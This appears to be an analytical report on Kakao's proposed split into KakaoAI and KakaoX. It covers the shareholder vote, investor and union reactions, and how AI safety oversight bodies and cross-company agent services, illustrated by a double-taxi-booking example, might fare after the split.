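Kakao has moved the shareholder vote on the split from 17 December 2026 to 15 January 2027. The split would take effect on 1 February 2027 instead of 1 January, and shares in the two companies would start trading on 25 February. *카카오, 인적분할 일정 한 달 연기···카카오AI 출범 내년 2월로* (유, 2026) attributes the delay to the review of KakaoAI's stock-market listing, which needed more time.

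In legal terms, KakaoX is today's Kakao under a new name, and KakaoAI is a new company. Neither will own the other, and each shareholder will receive shares in both. Someone with 100 Kakao shares would get about 61 in KakaoX and 39 in KakaoAI. The August plan had a ratio of 64 to 36, but Kakao later assigned another 263.6 billion won to KakaoAI, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 카카오 인적분할 내년 2월로⋯1500억원 규모 자사주는 조기 소각*.

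The plan needs two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a third of all issued shares in favour. If holders of 60% of the shares vote, holders of 40% have to vote in favour, and slightly more than 20% could block the split. About 1.5 million small shareholders own 64.83% of Kakao, so the founder cannot pass the plan alone.

### Why Kakao wants to split

Kim Do-young, who would run KakaoX, argued that the affiliates take up too much of the parent's attention. Over five years, 23 of the board's major decisions, or about 85%, concerned subsidiaries. So did 84% of the 32 investment reviews in the past year, according to *Seizing the AI Golden Opportunity* (Lee, 2026). Kim feared that Kakao would miss its chance to lead in consumer AI if it didn't speed up.

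The other main reason was the share price. Securities firms valued the group's businesses at 34.2 trillion won in total, while Kakao's average market value over three months was 16.8 trillion. Kakao hopes investors will value KakaoAI as an AI company once they can buy its shares separately.

The figures on board decisions show where the directors spent their time, but not that this slowed any AI product. Lee (2026) reported in *From “100 CEOs” to “Two Engines”* that when a journalist asked about delays, Kim said it was difficult to give specific examples. Lee also pointed out that Naver and Google have kept AI and their other businesses together, so a split is not the only way to compete.

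The plan could still help with AI safety. KakaoAI's directors would no longer have to discuss the taxi company's investments or the bank's share sales, and could spend more time on the risks of an assistant that handles payments. Kakao has promised each company a board suited to its business. But Kakao wants the split so it can move faster, which may leave reviewers less time.

### How shareholders and staff reacted

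Kakao's shares fell 7.49% on the day of the announcement. *Kakao spin-off plan faces lingering investor distrust* (Nam, 2026) reports that the fall wiped out 1.8 trillion won of market value. Kakao had already angered investors by listing its games company, bank and payments company separately. Unlike those listings, the new plan gives shareholders shares in both companies directly, but many evidently still distrust it. Kim So-hye, an analyst at Hanwha Investment & Securities, said Kakao had yet to prove that its AI could make money.

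Act, an online platform for small shareholders, publicly asked Kakao whether the split had enough benefits. Newsway reported that Act wanted measures to raise shareholder value but did not oppose the split unconditionally. Some small shareholders thought an internal reorganisation would be enough.

Kakao's union went further and said it would lobby the National Pension Service and other shareholders to defeat the plan. Its leader, Seo Seung-wook, wanted Kakao to diagnose its existing problems and present real reforms before discussing a split, according to 정 (2026), in *인적분할 반대" 카카오 노조, 12월 주총 부결 추진⋯사측 "소통 이어갈 것*. The union also demanded joint bargaining across all affiliates because it was worried about jobs.

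Management has been campaigning for votes since then. It met small shareholders in September and October, and in November it turned to foreign investors, who own 29% of the company, according to Edaily's *외국인 지분 29% 잡아라…카카오, 국내 넘어 해외서 '분할 설득전'* (2026). It also brought forward a plan to buy and cancel 150 billion won of the company's shares, about 1.16% of the total.

Chief financial officer Shin Jong-hwan said in October that Kakao will have to reconsider if shareholders reject the split. Shin would not say whether the company would try again, according to 정 (2026), in *[일문일답] 인적분할 주총 2개월 앞으로⋯소액주주 설득 나선 카카오 "자회사 매각 無*. Kim's statement about the CA Council applied only to the period after a split, so the Council could continue if shareholders vote no.

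Most of this argument is about share prices and jobs. The *Electronic Times*, a Korean technology newspaper, has come closest to the question of AI oversight. It called the lack of any governance covering both companies a problem that Kakao still had to solve, but it was writing about the group in general, not about AI.

### Who and what goes where

Kakao has decided where most of its businesses will go. The main source for this is 정 (2026), in *카카오, 카카오AI와 카카오X로 인적 분할⋯김범수 "AI 시대 성장 구조 재설계" [상보]*.

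| | KakaoAI | KakaoX |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Shina Chung | Kim Do-young |
| Businesses | KakaoTalk, maps, advertising, shopping and AI | Investment and support for affiliates |
| Subsidiaries | DK Techin, K&Works and other operating companies | KakaoBank, Kakao Pay, Kakao Pay Securities, Kakao Mobility, Kakao Entertainment, SM Entertainment, Kakao Piccoma and, at first, Kakao Enterprise |
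| Staff | Most of Kakao's headquarters staff | Not described in detail |
| AI models | Kakao's technology and models for the businesses it takes over | The affiliates keep running their own systems |

Kakao Enterprise would start under the investment company, even though it sells cloud and AI services. Kim said this was to comply with regulations but did not say which ones. Kakao is considering moving it to KakaoAI but has not decided, according to 정 (2026), in *[일문일답] 카카오 "인적분할, 주주가치 제고 위한 결정⋯카카오X, 지주사 전환 계획 無*. Kakao Enterprise's technology ethics committee would therefore initially be on the opposite side of the split from the AI Safety unit.

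Chung said that headquarters staff would basically move to KakaoAI on the same terms of employment. The AI Safety unit is part of headquarters, so it will probably move too, along with its knowledge of how to test the Kanana models. The people who coordinate ESG and compliance across the group have worked inside the parent company since February, so they may also move. KakaoX would then own the affiliates but have few of the staff who used to coordinate them.

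Employees may not yet know which company they will work for or what their duties will be. 유 (2026) reported in *인적분할 앞둔 카카오, 내부 불안 고조···CEO가 직접 중재 나섰다* that many were unsure of both in late August.

The split would also put shareholder influence and AI safety expertise in different companies. As a shareholder, KakaoX could vote on who joins Kakao Pay's board, but it would probably not have the AI Safety unit. KakaoAI would have the unit but no shares in Kakao Pay that it could use to press for a safety test. Kakao has both today, though it has rarely shown in public that it uses them together.

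Founder Kim Beom-su would be the main link between the companies, because Kim and Kim's personal company, K-Cube Holdings, would keep the same percentage of each. A large shareholder can press two boards to cooperate, but that does not replace having someone whose job is to check AI services.

### What happens to each oversight body?

Kim Do-young said the group would not need the CA Council or similar joint bodies, because the two companies would manage themselves independently. Kim also ruled out turning KakaoX into a holding company, a legal status under Korean competition law. KakaoX could still coordinate its affiliates as their shareholder, but Kim did not describe a new body to do this.

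The company was much less clear about the rest of the system.

| Body or tool | Where it belongs now | What Kakao said at the August briefing |
|---|---|---|
| CA Council | The group | Unnecessary after the split |
| Technology Ethics Subcommittee | The CA Council | No mention |
| Core checklist | The subcommittee | No mention |
| AI Safety unit | Kakao | No specific mention, but most headquarters staff go to KakaoAI |
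| ERM Committee | Kakao | No mention |
| Compliance and Trust Committee | Outside the group, under agreements with individual companies | No mention |

Kakao may have plans that it has not announced. The subcommittee continued after the Council's ESG Committee ended. Kakao also announced new group rules for AI agents in October, two months after the board approved the split. Kakao seems unlikely to have written rules for the whole group if it intended to abandon them within months, but the companies would still need someone to update them.

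After the split, KakaoBank or Kakao Mobility could keep using the core checklist or copy the useful questions into its own forms. Without the subcommittee, though, an affiliate would have nowhere to file the completed form, and different versions would probably develop. The replacement checklist, due by the end of 2026, might be in use for only a month or so before the split.

The ERM Committee belongs to Kakao, whose legal identity will continue in KakaoX while most of its staff and services move to KakaoAI. If the committee stays with KakaoX, KakaoAI will need a new body to approve its AI services. Moving the committee to KakaoAI would disturb AI reviews less, since the department heads who know KakaoTalk would still be doing them, but KakaoX would then need a new body for its own risks.

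The **Compliance and Trust Committee** depends less on the Council, because each company has its own agreement with the committee. Kakao's agreement may continue with KakaoX. The committee's authority over KakaoAI would depend on whether the split plan transfers that agreement or KakaoAI's board signs a new one. Until then, the company with the group's most widely used AI assistant could be outside the committee's oversight.

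The affiliates would lose less oversight than readers might expect from the list of bodies. The subcommittee apparently never had a veto over their AI services, and KakaoBank would still rate its own models after the split. Oversight would weaken more for services that several companies provide together, because the subcommittee brings their AI staff together and collects their checklists.

### One taxi, three companies

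Kakao wants more of these joint services. Its planned agents would pass a user's request to other services and specialised agents, then complete it, including payment. Kakao has already built tools that connect outside services to its agents, including Kakao Tools in ChatGPT for Kakao, according to Asia Business Daily's *Reappointment as Inside Director Approved at Shareholders' Meeting*.

Suppose a user asks a KakaoAI agent for a taxi home. The agent sends the booking to Kakao Mobility, which is busy and takes ten seconds to answer. The agent treats the booking as failed and sends it again. Two taxis set off, the user gets into the first, and Kakao Pay charges a cancellation fee for the second.

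Each system did what its developers intended. The agent retried a failed request, Kakao Mobility accepted two valid bookings, and Kakao Pay collected a fee the user had agreed to in the terms of service. The mistake appears only when someone tests all three together. Kakao's October rules include a category for an agent's interactions with other software, so a reviewer in today's group could at least classify the problem.

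With separate systems, each company would review its own part. KakaoAI could test the agent with a simulated taxi service, but the simulation might always respond within a second. Kakao Mobility could later change its booking software and complete its own review without any duty to warn KakaoAI. Kakao Pay might notice hundreds of complaints about fees and treat them as a customer service matter, and nobody would be responsible for finding the common cause.

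A **contract between the companies** could prevent this by requiring the agent to give every booking a unique number, so that Kakao Mobility would recognise the second request as a repeat. It could also require joint tests before an update, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and specify who refunds the user and who can cut the connection. Unlike the subcommittee's advice, these terms would be enforceable.

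Kakao seems likely to use contracts anyway. Kim said the companies would agree on how to share data and infrastructure, and would trade with each other on market terms. Kakao is also preparing a group membership scheme that links KakaoTalk with taxis, shopping and entertainment through "services and contracts" rather than shareholdings, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 주주 환원 계획은, 분할 후 주가는 어떻게⋯소액주주 설득 나선 카카오*. Kakao has not said whether any of these contracts would cover AI safety.

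But a contract mainly protects the companies that sign it. The driver of the second taxi has lost time and perhaps another fare, and takes no part in the negotiations. The agent might also always choose Kakao Mobility, even when a rival's taxi is cheaper or closer. Both KakaoAI and Kakao Mobility could profit from that, so neither would have much reason to forbid it. Separate contracts would also become hard to manage. Six companies that all connected to each other would need 15 contracts, and a fix in one would not automatically apply to the other 14.

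A **shared voluntary body** would be better at spotting such patterns. If KakaoBank saw an agent send the same transfer twice, its staff could warn the taxi company before the same thing happened there. The members could maintain a shared test for repeated requests and ask outside experts, such as the subcommittee's seven current outside advisers, whether the agent treats drivers and rival taxi services fairly.

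Such a body would be much like the consensus-based committee that Kakao ran from 2022 to 2024. It could not order a refund or disconnect the agent on a Friday night, and a company that disliked its advice could ignore it or leave. KakaoX and KakaoAI will also have different shareholders as people sell their stock in one company and keep it in the other, so their managers may become less willing to share unflattering test results.

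The best arrangement would probably combine contracts with the shared body. Contracts would cover money, incidents and the power to disconnect, while the shared body would handle fairness to people who aren't party to the contracts. The companies may not have long to decide, since Kakao plans to open Kanana Space to many more users in 2027.
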